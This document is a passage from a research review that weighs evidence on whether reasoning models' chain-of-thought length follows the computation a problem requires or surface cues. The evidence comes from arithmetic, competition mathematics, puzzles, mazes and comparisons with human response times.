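Adding more questions of the same kind would be of limited help, because the benchmark kept only questions that a non-thinking model always got right. This filter removed many of the questions on which thinking might have helped, and the gain on the rest cannot exceed the small share that a model gets wrong. If numeric questions did need more thinking on average before filtering, the filter would have removed much of the evidence.

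Turning thinking off also does not necessarily stop a model from reasoning, since it can still write substantial working in the visible answer, which the count of thinking tokens leaves out. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) measured the complete output of Qwen3-235B with thinking off and found an average of 47 words on first-grade arithmetic problems and 127 on fifth-grade ones.

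If a model writes "1 metre = 100 centimetres, so the rod is 100 centimetres long" in its visible answer, it has done the calculation there, and a separate chain of thought adds nothing to its accuracy. Testing the model with and without the chain therefore compares long working with short working. If accuracy were the same in both cases, that would show the long chain was unnecessary, but the question might still need more computation than one about a composer's name.

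### Direct answers against written working

A cleaner test compares answers given after written reasoning with answers given immediately. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, before reasoning models were common. They prompted 14 ordinary language models on 20 datasets, either to answer at once or to think step by step, and checked that the direct answers came early in the output. They also collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 earlier papers.

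In the earlier papers, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, it raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 56.8%. The study's own experiments showed the same pattern, with gains as large as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems.

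Sprague and colleagues also divided the questions in MMLU by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions where one appeared in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step prompting. On the remaining questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as step-by-step answers.

This finding supports the computation hypothesis better than the surface-feature one. The equals sign counts even if it appears only in the model's response, and a model usually writes one because it is calculating. The sign therefore identifies questions that involved some calculation, whatever their wording. A numeric question such as the one about Russia's time zones would normally fall in the group without an equals sign.

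Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution to see what written working contributes. A model first wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem, and then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. On many datasets, having the plan alone explained little of the gain from written working. Most of the gain came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of intermediate results, which a Python interpreter or logic solver usually did better than the model. So written working helps most where there is something to calculate, as the computation hypothesis requires.

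They also report that answer format makes little difference to where step-by-step prompting helps. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that a numeric answer by itself requires reasoning, because they compared multiple choice, short answers and free responses rather than numeric and non-numeric answers.

### Length and need on graded arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues measured how the benefit and length of thinking change as problems get harder. They used ASDiv, a collection of arithmetic word problems graded by school year, and GSM8K, which they consider harder than fifth-grade ASDiv. The table shows their results for Qwen3-235B, with the gain in percentage points.

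| Problems | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Gain | Words of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 2.6 | 256 |
| ASDiv, grade 2 | 92.9% | 95.9% | 2.9 | 275 |
| ASDiv, grade 3 | 89.0% | 96.8% | 7.8 | 350 |
| ASDiv, grade 4 | 83.4% | 93.4% | 10.0 | 451 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 14.4 | 554 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 16.8 | 890 |

Length and gain both increase at every level. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 15 points on GSM8K in their text, but the gain calculated from their table is 16.75. Nearly all of these problems ask for a number, so the type of answer cannot explain why the model writes three and a half times as much on GSM8K as on first-grade problems. The number of steps can explain the difference, although harder problems also tend to be longer and contain more numbers.

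Even on the first-grade problems, the model writes 256 words of reasoning for a gain of 2.6 points, or five questions out of 195. Gains of this size may be real, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as negligible. Qwen3-32B got ten of the same 195 problems wrong without thinking and none wrong with it. If thinking made no difference, a difference this large would occur about twice in a thousand trials. A little reasoning therefore seems useful even on problems this easy. On GSM8K, by contrast, the gain is large, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that 80% of the extra computation brings no measurable improvement.

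Their questions about dates separate computation from appearance more clearly. One version asks for the date 10 years, 0 months and 21 days after 26 February 1068. A harder version asks for the date 3,674 days after it. The answer to both is 19 March 1078. The harder question contains fewer numbers, but the model has to convert days into years and allow for leap years. Qwen3-235B wrote an average of 535 words of reasoning on the easier questions and 2,256 on the harder ones. All six Qwen3 models in this comparison wrote more on the harder version, 1.6 to 4.2 times as much.

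The extra work was also necessary. Accuracy on the harder version was between 3% and 32% without thinking and between 53% and 90% with it. This is strong evidence that reasoning length responds to the computation required among questions that look much alike. Doubling or tripling the number of days had no consistent effect on length, but a larger number of days doesn't necessarily add many steps if the model counts in whole years.

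Zhang and colleagues also used these questions to test whether repeated checking helps. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divide each chain into passages that each proposed an answer, then tried stopping the chain after two consecutive checks of the same answer. This halved the average output of both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B, but accuracy rose from 53% to 62% for Qwen3-235B and fell from 84% to 69% for Qwen3-32B. Allowing a third check raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 80%.

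So checking does help with difficult calculations, at least for some models, but on easy problems it soon becomes repetitive. In one chain that Zhang and colleagues print, Qwen3-235B calculates that a doctor has one hour left for paperwork, repeats the whole calculation, considers whether he takes breaks, and then confirms that 480 minutes is eight hours, all without changing its answer.

### Recalled numbers

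None of this explains why a model would reason at length when it only has to recall a number. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models retrieve facts they could hardly retrieve otherwise, even when the question involves no intermediate steps. It identifies two causes. Generating tokens gives the model extra computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts can help it recall the right one.

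The effect is large in leading models, which can recall 10–20% of facts only with thinking on, according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller open models on SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, and found much less benefit from thinking. Qwen3-235B went from 12.75% to 15% correct, while Qwen3-32B fell from 8.75% to 7.25%. These models may never have stored most of the facts, in which case thinking could not help the models recall them.

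A model may therefore need some thinking to recall an obscure number. But the same is true of an obscure name, so this would explain longer chains on numeric questions only if numbers are harder to recall than names. It also has little bearing on the easy questions in OptimalThinkingBench, which Llama-4-Maverick reliably answered without a thinking mode.

Experiments that prompt models to reason more or less support the same conclusion. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two collections of factual questions. When Aggarwal and colleagues added a similar instruction to their easy questions, Qwen3 models wrote about 10% more and were 0.3 points less accurate. Telling the models not to overthink cut their thinking tokens by 23% without changing average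 accuracy, so at least that much of their reasoning on easy questions was unnecessary.

Questions with numeric answers don't reliably produce longer chains of thought. All eight Qwen3 models in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote more on SimpleQA than on first-grade arithmetic. Qwen3-235B averaged 953 words of thought on SimpleQA and 256 on the arithmetic. The SimpleQA questions were far harder for the models, so uncertainty about a fact can evidently lengthen a chain more than a simple sum does.

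Qwen3-235B solved 97% of the first-grade problems with visible working that averaged 47 words, including the answer, which gives a rough idea of how much length an easy calculation can justify. If some of the numeric questions in OptimalThinkingBench involve a conversion or a short sum, that could explain a few dozen extra words on those questions, or perhaps twice as many if the model checks its result. It cannot explain hundreds of tokens on a question where the model only has to recall a number.

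## Reasoning length on graded mathematics problems and on puzzles of known size

Zhang and colleagues' results on arithmetic and date questions suggest that reasoning chains get longer with the number of steps when all the questions are of one kind. Competition mathematics covers a much wider range of difficulty, and researchers can choose or count the exact number of steps in puzzles and mazes.

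### Competition mathematics

For *HARP*, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,409 problems from American school mathematics contests held between 1950 and 2024. They sorted the problems into six levels using expert ratings of each contest's difficulty, and ran ten models from 2024 on the 4,780 problems with short answers that a program can check. All ten wrote more on the harder levels.

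Only two of the ten models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were reasoning models. The other eight, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had presumably not been trained to think longer about hard problems, so something else must explain the trend. Yue and colleagues point out that human-written solutions to these problems also get longer from level to level, and they suggest that the models learned from such text how long solutions usually are. That would be a learned cue, and a reliable one here, but the computation hypothesis predicts the same trend.

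Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, found a similar trend in OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. They divided the 4,428 Olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH into four tiers of difficulty. On average, the models used more reasoning tokens on the higher tiers, although all of them used more on third-tier geometry problems than on fourth-tier ones.

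At medium effort, o3-mini solved more problems than the older o1-mini with almost the same distribution of reasoning lengths, so a model can improve without reasoning at greater length. At high effort, o3-mini used at least twice as many tokens on every kind of problem, including those it could already solve at medium effort, and its accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Raising the effort setting seems to lengthen reasoning on all problems, not just those that need it.

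A rising token count does not show what the tokens are used for. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) divided responses into solution rounds, each a stretch of output that states an answer. For 2+3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, produced 13 rounds and 901 tokens. It reached the right answer after 39 tokens, and later rounds redid the sum in binary and Roman numerals.

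The models used more rounds on easier problems. On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 rounds at Levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 at Levels 4 and 5, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9, but both models used more tokens in total at higher levels. The same pattern appears across the collections in the table, which are listed from easiest to hardest. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no thinking mode, always gives a single solution.

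| Collection | QwQ rounds | QwQ tokens | R1 rounds | R1 tokens | Llama tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 3.5 | 742 | 4.5 | 845 | 166 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 773 | 4.3 | 1,056 | 220 |
| MATH500 | 3.2 | 2,408 | 4.3 | 2,704 | 553 |

Dividing tokens by rounds gives about 190 tokens per round for R1 on ASDiv and about 630 on MATH500. The chains are longer on harder problems because each solution is longer, even though R1 repeats the solution slightly fewer times.

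The Llama column roughly shows how long a plain solution is. R1 writes 5.1 times as much as Llama on ASDiv, 4.8 times on GSM8K and 4.9 times on MATH500, so its length is close to a fixed multiple of a plain solution's. This fits the computation hypothesis rather well, if we allow for repetition that lengthens responses by a constant factor. Much of that extra length is overthinking, since when a response from either reasoning model contained the right answer, the first round already had it in more than 92% of cases.

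The fixed multiple does not hold for the easiest questions. On "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", the reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary ones. Reasoning models may do a minimum amount of checking on any arithmetic question. Llama's own solutions to hard problems may be long for the reason Yue and colleagues suggest, in which case R1 has only amplified an existing tendency.

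### Difficulty measured by the model's own results

The studies above rely on human grades of difficulty. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, used the model's error rate instead. They had four open models answer each of 90 problems from three mathematics competitions 20 times. For each model, they then split the problems into three equal groups by success rate. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens.

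| Model | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third | Hard third, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B (Nvidia) | 5,700 | 14,600 | 16,600 | 12,400 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | 5,300 | 13,300 | 15,700 | 14,400 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 8,400 | 15,600 | 22,300 | 19,100 |
| R1-0528 (DeepSeek) | 13,000 | 15,500 | 28,400 | 23,000 |

All four models write at least twice as much on the hard third as on the easy third. But wrong answers tend to have longer chains, so a group with many wrong answers would have a higher average length even if the problems themselves had no effect. Counting only correct answers removes most of this distortion. Their chains are still 1.8 to 2.9 times as long on the hard third, so the problems themselves do affect length.

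Within a single question, the relationship is reversed. Always picking the shortest of Nemotron's chains for each competition problem gives 63.4% correct answers, compared with 28.9% for always picking the longest. For R1-0528 the figures are 83.3% and 58.9%. The shortest chain was more accurate than the longest for every model on every test, but not always more accurate than one picked at random.

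The likely reason is that a chain grows when an attempt runs into trouble. Hassid and colleagues counted words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "however". On the competition problems, Nemotron's incorrect chains contained an average of 269 such words, compared with 106 in its correct chains. Longer chains have room for more of these words, but the difference remained in nearly all cases when the researchers compared chains of similar length.

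Reasoning length therefore depends both on how much work a problem usually takes and on how badly a particular attempt is going. Only the first reflects computation that the question requires. Ballon and colleagues found the same in OpenAI's models. After they adjusted for difficulty tier and subject, accuracy was lower by 3.2 percentage points per additional 1,000 reasoning tokens for o1-mini, 2.0 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.8 for o3-mini at high effort.

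One exception in Hassid and colleagues' results is the hardest third of GPQA, a collection of expert-level science questions, where correct chains were no shorter than incorrect ones. The questions are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers at that level are probably lucky guesses.

Two questions that a model always gets right have the same error rate, even if one is harder. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, used a second model to tell such questions apart. They had R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B (the same model with further training on competition mathematics) each answer every question in GSM8K and MATH ten times. They called a question easy for a model if all ten answers were right and hard if all ten were wrong. A question that is easy for only one of the two models is presumably a little harder than one that is easy for both.

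Chain length mostly followed this small difference in difficulty. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 on those that were easy only for it. The same comparison for R1-Distill gave 2,323 and 3,126 tokens. On GSM8K, DeepScaleR's average rose from 1,015 to 1,349 tokens, while R1-Distill's did not change significantly. Neither model gave any wrong answers in the groups compared for it, so failed attempts cannot account for the longer chains. This is some of the better evidence that length follows even small differences in difficulty.

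The pattern did not hold consistently among hard questions. In MATH, DeepScaleR wrote more on questions that neither model ever solved, presumably the hardest, than on questions that only it always failed (5,846 tokens against 5,240), but in GSM8K it wrote less (2,752 against 3,827). R1-Distill wrote less on the MATH questions that neither model solved than on those that only it always failed (6,500 against 7,387). Su and colleagues conclude that on problems beyond their ability the models either do not detect the added difficulty or lack the knowledge to respond to it. The MATH figures are less informative, however, because the researchers stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens. Since one group averaged 7,387, many of its responses must have reached that limit, and their full lengths are unknown.

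### Puzzles that grow

Puzzles allow difficulty to be measured without relying on graders or on a model's failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four puzzles. These were the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change places; River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present; and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

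The Tower of Hanoi nearly fits the case of "same look, more computation". The prompt gives the same rules and worked example at every size, so going from three disks to seven changes only a few characters but raises the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127. Thinking tokens rose as the researchers added disks, as the computation hypothesis predicts. A model could also have learned that more disks mean a longer solution, and this puzzle can't distinguish the two explanations because the number of disks determines the number of moves.

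The reasoning chains stopped growing near the puzzle size at which accuracy fell to zero, and then got shorter, although most were far below the length limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers interpret this as a limit on how far such models can scale their reasoning with problem complexity.

Critics replied mainly that the models failed because of the token limit, not because they lacked the ability to solve the puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi solution has to list every move, so its length roughly doubles with each added disk. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. A short chain of reasoning would then be a reasonable response to a task the model could not finish. Critics also objected that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution,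 because the rules make it impossible to get that many pairs across in a three-seat boat.

In their revised version, the Apple researchers removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They rejected the rest of the criticism because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution has only 127 or 255 moves. In failed attempts with eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 or 50. Random sampling of tokens over a long list did not explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time with random sampling and never without it.

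This supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about length. At 11 or 12 disks, a chain could still be short because the model describes the general method instead of listing thousands of moves. The smaller puzzles are better evidence about length. Models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. Lists that short fit easily in a model's output, and the researchers report the same rise and fall in length for most combinations of model and puzzle.

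*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses Tents, a puzzle whose answer stays short. The player places tents on a grid so that each tree has its own tent beside it, no two tents touch, and the number of tents in each row and column matches a given total. The answer is the completed grid, so a 10-by-10 puzzle needs only 100 entries. A known procedure solves Tents in time proportional to the number of cells, so reasoning length should grow linearly with the number of cells if it follows the amount of computation required.

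On the puzzles they solved, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came fairly close to this. Their chains grew at similar rates as the grid got larger, though R1's were always longer. QwQ-32B-Preview fitted the line less well, but it solved few puzzles larger than about 20 cells. No model solved a grid of more than 100 cells. o3-mini's chains were longest at around that size and got shorter on larger grids. A grid a little larger than 10 by 10 takes only a few hundred tokens to write out, so the length of the answer cannot explain the decrease. The other models showed no similar decrease.

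Higher effort settings made o3-mini's reasoning chains grow faster with grid size. They let it solve larger puzzles but also added tokens on small ones it could already solve, much as Ballon and colleagues found on Omni-MATH.

A larger Tents grid makes the prompt longer, so a model whose chains simply grew with the prompt would produce the same straight line. The Tower of Hanoi prompt doesn't grow with the puzzle, yet length still rises with size, so the two puzzles together make a stronger case than either alone. They also show the limit of the computation hypothesis, which predicts ever longer chains for ever larger puzzles but doesn't cover what a model writes once it can't solve the puzzle.

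### Mazes and distance from the training data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the models above were trained on. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own model from scratch on only mazes.

They generated 500,000 mazes on their 30-by-30 grid with Wilson's algorithm, which carves corridors without loops, and picked a random start and goal in each. They then solved every maze with A\*, which keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. At each step, A\* explores the listed cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and an estimate of the distance left. The estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. They recorded each operation as a short line of text, with "create" for a cell that A\* adds to the list and "close" for one that it explores, so the length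 of the resulting trace is proportional to the number of operations.

They took the design of a small Qwen model and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Starting from random values, they trained the model to read a maze, write out the trace and then give the path. It gave a valid path for 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same type.

The next test used 100 grids with no walls, where the task is only to walk to the goal. The model found a valid path in 5 of them. Its traces bore little relation to those of A\*, and on some of the easiest grids it reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a solution.

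*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between the lengths of the model's trace and the A\* trace in the same set-up. The Searchformer-style mazes in the table have randomly placed walls and can contain loops, unlike the training mazes.

| Test mazes | Valid paths | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, as in training | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
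| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Five types together | not applicable | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and a few extremely long traces can lower it sharply. The Spearman correlation compares only their order. A Spearman value of 0.98 means that, on familiar mazes, the model's trace lengths put the mazes in almost exactly the same order as A\*'s did. The relationship disappeared on unfamiliar mazes.

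Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem takes. When length seems to follow difficulty, they attribute this to approximate recall of similar examples. If this holds for large models, the trends in competition mathematics might appear only because competition problems are so common in the training data.

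The results support a weaker conclusion, that length stops following A\* on unfamiliar mazes. To show that length follows distance from the training set instead, the researchers would have to measure that distance for each maze and compare it with the length of the trace. The model also solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes. A model that cannot carry out a procedure will not produce traces of the right length, so the missing correlation may reflect this failure more than the mazes' unfamiliarity. On Wilson mazes, where the model can carry out the procedure, length follows the computation almost perfectly.

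The empty grids are also less simple for A\* than for a person. Suppose the goal is 20 rows and 20 columns from the start. The shortest path takes 40 moves, but all 441 cells in the square between start and goal have the same sum of distance travelled and distance left. Depending on how it breaks ties, A\* may explore a few dozen of them or nearly all. The same grids would rank differently under another method, such as walking straight to the goal.

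This model also differs greatly from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. It is about a thousand times smaller than the largest open models, was not trained on language, and learned only by imitating example traces. That kind of training alone can determine the length of a chain. A model with broader training might recognise an empty grid as an easy case.

Another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues gives stronger grounds for doubt. They shuffled the training traces so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with a different maze's trace, which made the trace's length unrelated to the maze. The resulting model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on the right traces and 10.0% for a model trained without traces. Writing a trace helped, but its length and content did not have to fit the problem. This agrees with the finding in *Thinking to Recall* that extra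 tokens can help a model whatever they contain. A long chain can therefore be useful without recording the steps a question requires.

### Comparing different kinds of problem

Comparing reasoning lengths between two kinds of problem requires a common scale of difficulty, and the number of moves is not one. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, yet failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take ten or twenty. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and seldom appeared in the models' training data. They therefore compare difficulty mainly within each type of puzzle rather than between types.

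Human grades have the same limitation. On Omni-MATH, models used the most reasoning tokens on discrete mathematics and relatively few on algebra and calculus. Ballon and colleagues suggest that discrete mathematics problems involve more combinations and steps, which is plausible, since a counting problem may require checking many cases. But models also got more of these problems wrong, and failed attempts are longer. The same pattern would appear if models wrote more whenever a problem mentioned arrangements or graphs.

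*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes tests that do not need a scale of difficulty. It starts from a "compute law" that reasoning length should increase in proportion to the complexity of the question. It follows that a more complex question should get at least as much reasoning as a less complex one (*monotonicity*), and that two unrelated questions in one prompt should get as much reasoning as they would get in total if asked separately (*compositionality*).

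Suppose a model writes 400 tokens to answer "What is 17 times 24?" and 100 to answer "How many legs does a spider have?" If the multiplication question also asks the model to subtract 9 from the product, monotonicity requires at least 400 tokens, because the model has to do the same multiplication and then another step. If a single prompt contains both original questions, compositionality requires about 500 tokens. Both tests can be applied without knowing how hard the questions are.

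The paper tested ten reasoning models and found that most satisfied monotonicity reasonably well but not compositionality. It then fine-tuned models to bring their reasoning length on combined questions closer to the sum of the lengths for the separate questions, and it reports that this also improved accuracy on several benchmarks. The monotonicity result agrees with the trends on graded problems and on puzzles below the size at which models fail. The steps in two unrelated questions add up, so the failure of compositionality shows that reasoning length is not simply a count of steps.

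Even a model that passed both tests could reason longer about a question just because its answer is a number. Suppose it wrote 300 tokens on the spider question and 50 on an equally easy question that asks for the name of a capital city. It would satisfy compositionality if it wrote 350 tokens on the pair, and monotonicity if it wrote more on each question when that question was made harder. The rising lengths on graded problems and puzzles do not rule out this bias either. To detect it, researchers need a measure of difficulty that applies to both kinds of question, such as the time people take to answer them.

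## Reasoning length compared with human response times

Human response times give a common measure of difficulty for sums, logic problems and everyday judgements. If numbers alone made models reason longer, a numeric question should get a longer chain of reasoning than other questions that take people the same time to answer.

### Seven kinds of problem

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the length of models' reasoning chains with the time people needed for the same problems. An early version of the study covered four kinds of problem, and the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025 covered seven. According to *The cost of thinking*, an MIT News article from the lead researchers' university, the team timed people to the millisecond but counted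 tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) later gave most of these problems to other models. The table lists those problems by average chain length in Hu and Wang's results, from shortest to longest.

| Task | What each problem asks for | Problems | People tested |
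|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (half in digits, half in words) | the result of an addition or subtraction | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | what follows from two premises | 32 | 24 |
| Logic-ALE | whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | what follows from a chain of comparisons | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | a judgement about causes in a short story | 144 | 58 |

Counting the two arithmetic formats separately gives six tasks. The seventh is ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

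Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.57 between DeepSeek-R1's chain length and human response time within a task, and 0.97 between the averages of the seven tasks. Within tasks, then, human times account for about a third of the variation in chain length (0.57² = 0.32). Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites lower correlations for some tasks, including 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, and adds that the findings held for five more open models.

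The higher correlation, 0.97, is based on only seven points, two of which are arithmetic. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to nearly 1, so the relationship is strong but may be weaker than 0.97.

According to MIT News, arithmetic was the fastest task for people and took models the fewest tokens, while ARC was the slowest and took the most. This counts against the claim that numbers trigger long reasoning, because arithmetic problems written in digits have numbers in both the question and the answer, yet they got shorter chains than stories with numbers in neither.

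However, Aggarwal and colleagues compared numeric questions with other easy questions, whereas the stories here are much harder for people than the sums. Suppose digits added 100 tokens to every arithmetic chain, and a typical story needed 500 tokens more than a typical sum. Arithmetic would still have the shortest chains. The extra 100 tokens would also be hard to detect from the line that relates chain length to human time. Both arithmetic tasks are at the fast end of that line, so the extra tokens would mostly make the line less steep instead of placing arithmetic above it, and the correlation would hardly change.

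The learned-cue hypothesis can also explain short chains on bare sums. In training, "27 + 18" would have signalled a short calculation and a competition problem a long one, although both contain digits. The short chains on sums do rule out a crude version of the surface hypothesis, in which digits lengthen reasoning enough to outweigh everything else. ARC complicates even this conclusion, because language models normally receive its coloured grids as rows of digits. If this study did the same, the task with the longest chains also had the most digits in its prompts.

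### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Much of the argument is about whether models reason as people do rather than whether chain length follows difficulty, but one letter directly concerns length.

That letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with gpt-oss-120b. In the first, they varied the model's effort setting on six of the tasks and, in one condition, removed the reasoning chain altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if the correlation reflected human-like reasoning, using fewer tokens should have lowered accuracy and using more should have raised it.

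The result suggests that much of the reasoning on these tasks was overthinking. It doesn't show that length was unrelated to difficulty, because unnecessary text can also increase as problems get harder, as DeepSeek-R1's did in mathematics. Some tasks also left no room for improvement. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who co-wrote with Hu) reanalysed the same data and excluded arithmetic because all the reasoning models were already at the ceiling.

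The second experiment is more of a problem for the computation hypothesis. Vankov and colleagues took 12 additions from the original study, some with single-digit and some with two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues also object in their letter to long traces for problems as trivial as "2 + 2 = ?". QwQ-32B-Preview also wrote a long trace for 2+3.

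Vankov and colleagues suggest that the original correlation arose because harder problems had longer worked solutions in the training data. On this account, a model reproduces the pattern without responding to the difficulty of the problem it is given. This explanation is close to the learned-cue hypothesis. A correlation with human response times cannot rule it out, because features that usually accompany hard problems also accompany long human response times.

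The other two letters are about what such a correlation means. According to Hu and Wang's summary, Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that similar behaviour in two systems is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Presumably the point is that both take longer over longer journeys, even though they move by different mechanisms. Y. Hu argued that the reasoning chain may be a performance that helps the model generate its next tokens without recording its computation, and cited the maze experiments by Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues.

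De Varda and colleagues replied that the match between reasoning length and human response times is an empirical fact worth explaining, whatever mechanism produces it. They place the match at what they call the rational level, which concerns what problems demand of a solver and leaves open which steps the solver takes. They answered Y. Hu that a chain can measure the effort of thinking without recording it faithfully, just as people's spoken accounts of their reasoning can be incomplete. MIT News quotes de Varda making the same point, noting that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

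These replies are reasonable. Dujmović's and Y. Hu's objections matter little for the question of length, because a chain could misdescribe a computation and still grow with it. The reply to Vankov and colleagues matters more because in it De Varda and colleagues make a counter-claim about length. They hold that chains do grow with the complexity of a sum, and that "2 + 2" shows only that chains have a minimum length. Hu and Wang then tested this claim.

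### Sums in digits and in words

Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on all the tasks except ARC, at low, medium and high effort. Chain length correlated positively with human response time within every task and at every setting, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.91. Across the six task averages, the correlation was 0.89, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.99. Arithmetic again had the shortest chains and intuitive reasoning the longest.

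Hu and Wang's main finding is that the effort setting does not affect how closely reasoning length matches human response times. The statistical tests were inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. The stable correlation also shows little by Hu and Wang's own criterion. They explain in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting failed to change the length of the chains. On arithmetic, chains were practically the same length at high and low effort, and on the other tasks the differences were small compared with those between tasks. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as an upper limit on length, which may be right for these models, although high effort at least doubled o3-mini's chains on Olympiad problems.

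Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, problems without a carry against problems with one, two numbers against three, and one-digit against two-digit numbers. Across both formats and both models, this gave 16 comparisons per effort level and 48 in total. The models wrote longer reasoning chains for the harder problems in 47 of the 48. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which wrote almost the same amount for one-digit and two-digit problems in words.

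The 47 out of 48 figure overstates the evidence somewhat. Effort hardly changed the length of arithmetic chains, so the three effort levels are nearly repeats of one measurement. The two models also belong to the same family and worked on the same problems. The most cautious count is eight separate tests, four for each format. If the direction of each were a coin toss, all eight would come out right once in 256 times, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

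Two of the four comparisons, adding a third number and adding a second digit, also lengthen the question, so a model whose reasoning chains simply grew with the prompt would pass both tests. Subtraction problems can also be recognized by their minus sign.

The carry comparison doesn't have this weakness. In 23 + 14, the units add up to 7 and the tens to 3, and nothing is carried. In 27 + 15, the units add up to 12, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1 to the tens. Both questions contain two two-digit numbers and a plus sign, and no symbol marks the extra step. This is about as close as simple questions can come to differing in computation but not in appearance.

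For sums written in digits, people took significantly longer to answer when there was a carry (p = 0.007), and GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly longer reasoning at all three effort levels (p < 0.03). GPT-OSS-20B did not show the effect reliably, and the effect was not quite significant when the two models were pooled (p ≈ 0.08). For sums written in words, the carry effect was not significant in people (p = 0.26) or in the pooled models (p > 0.23).

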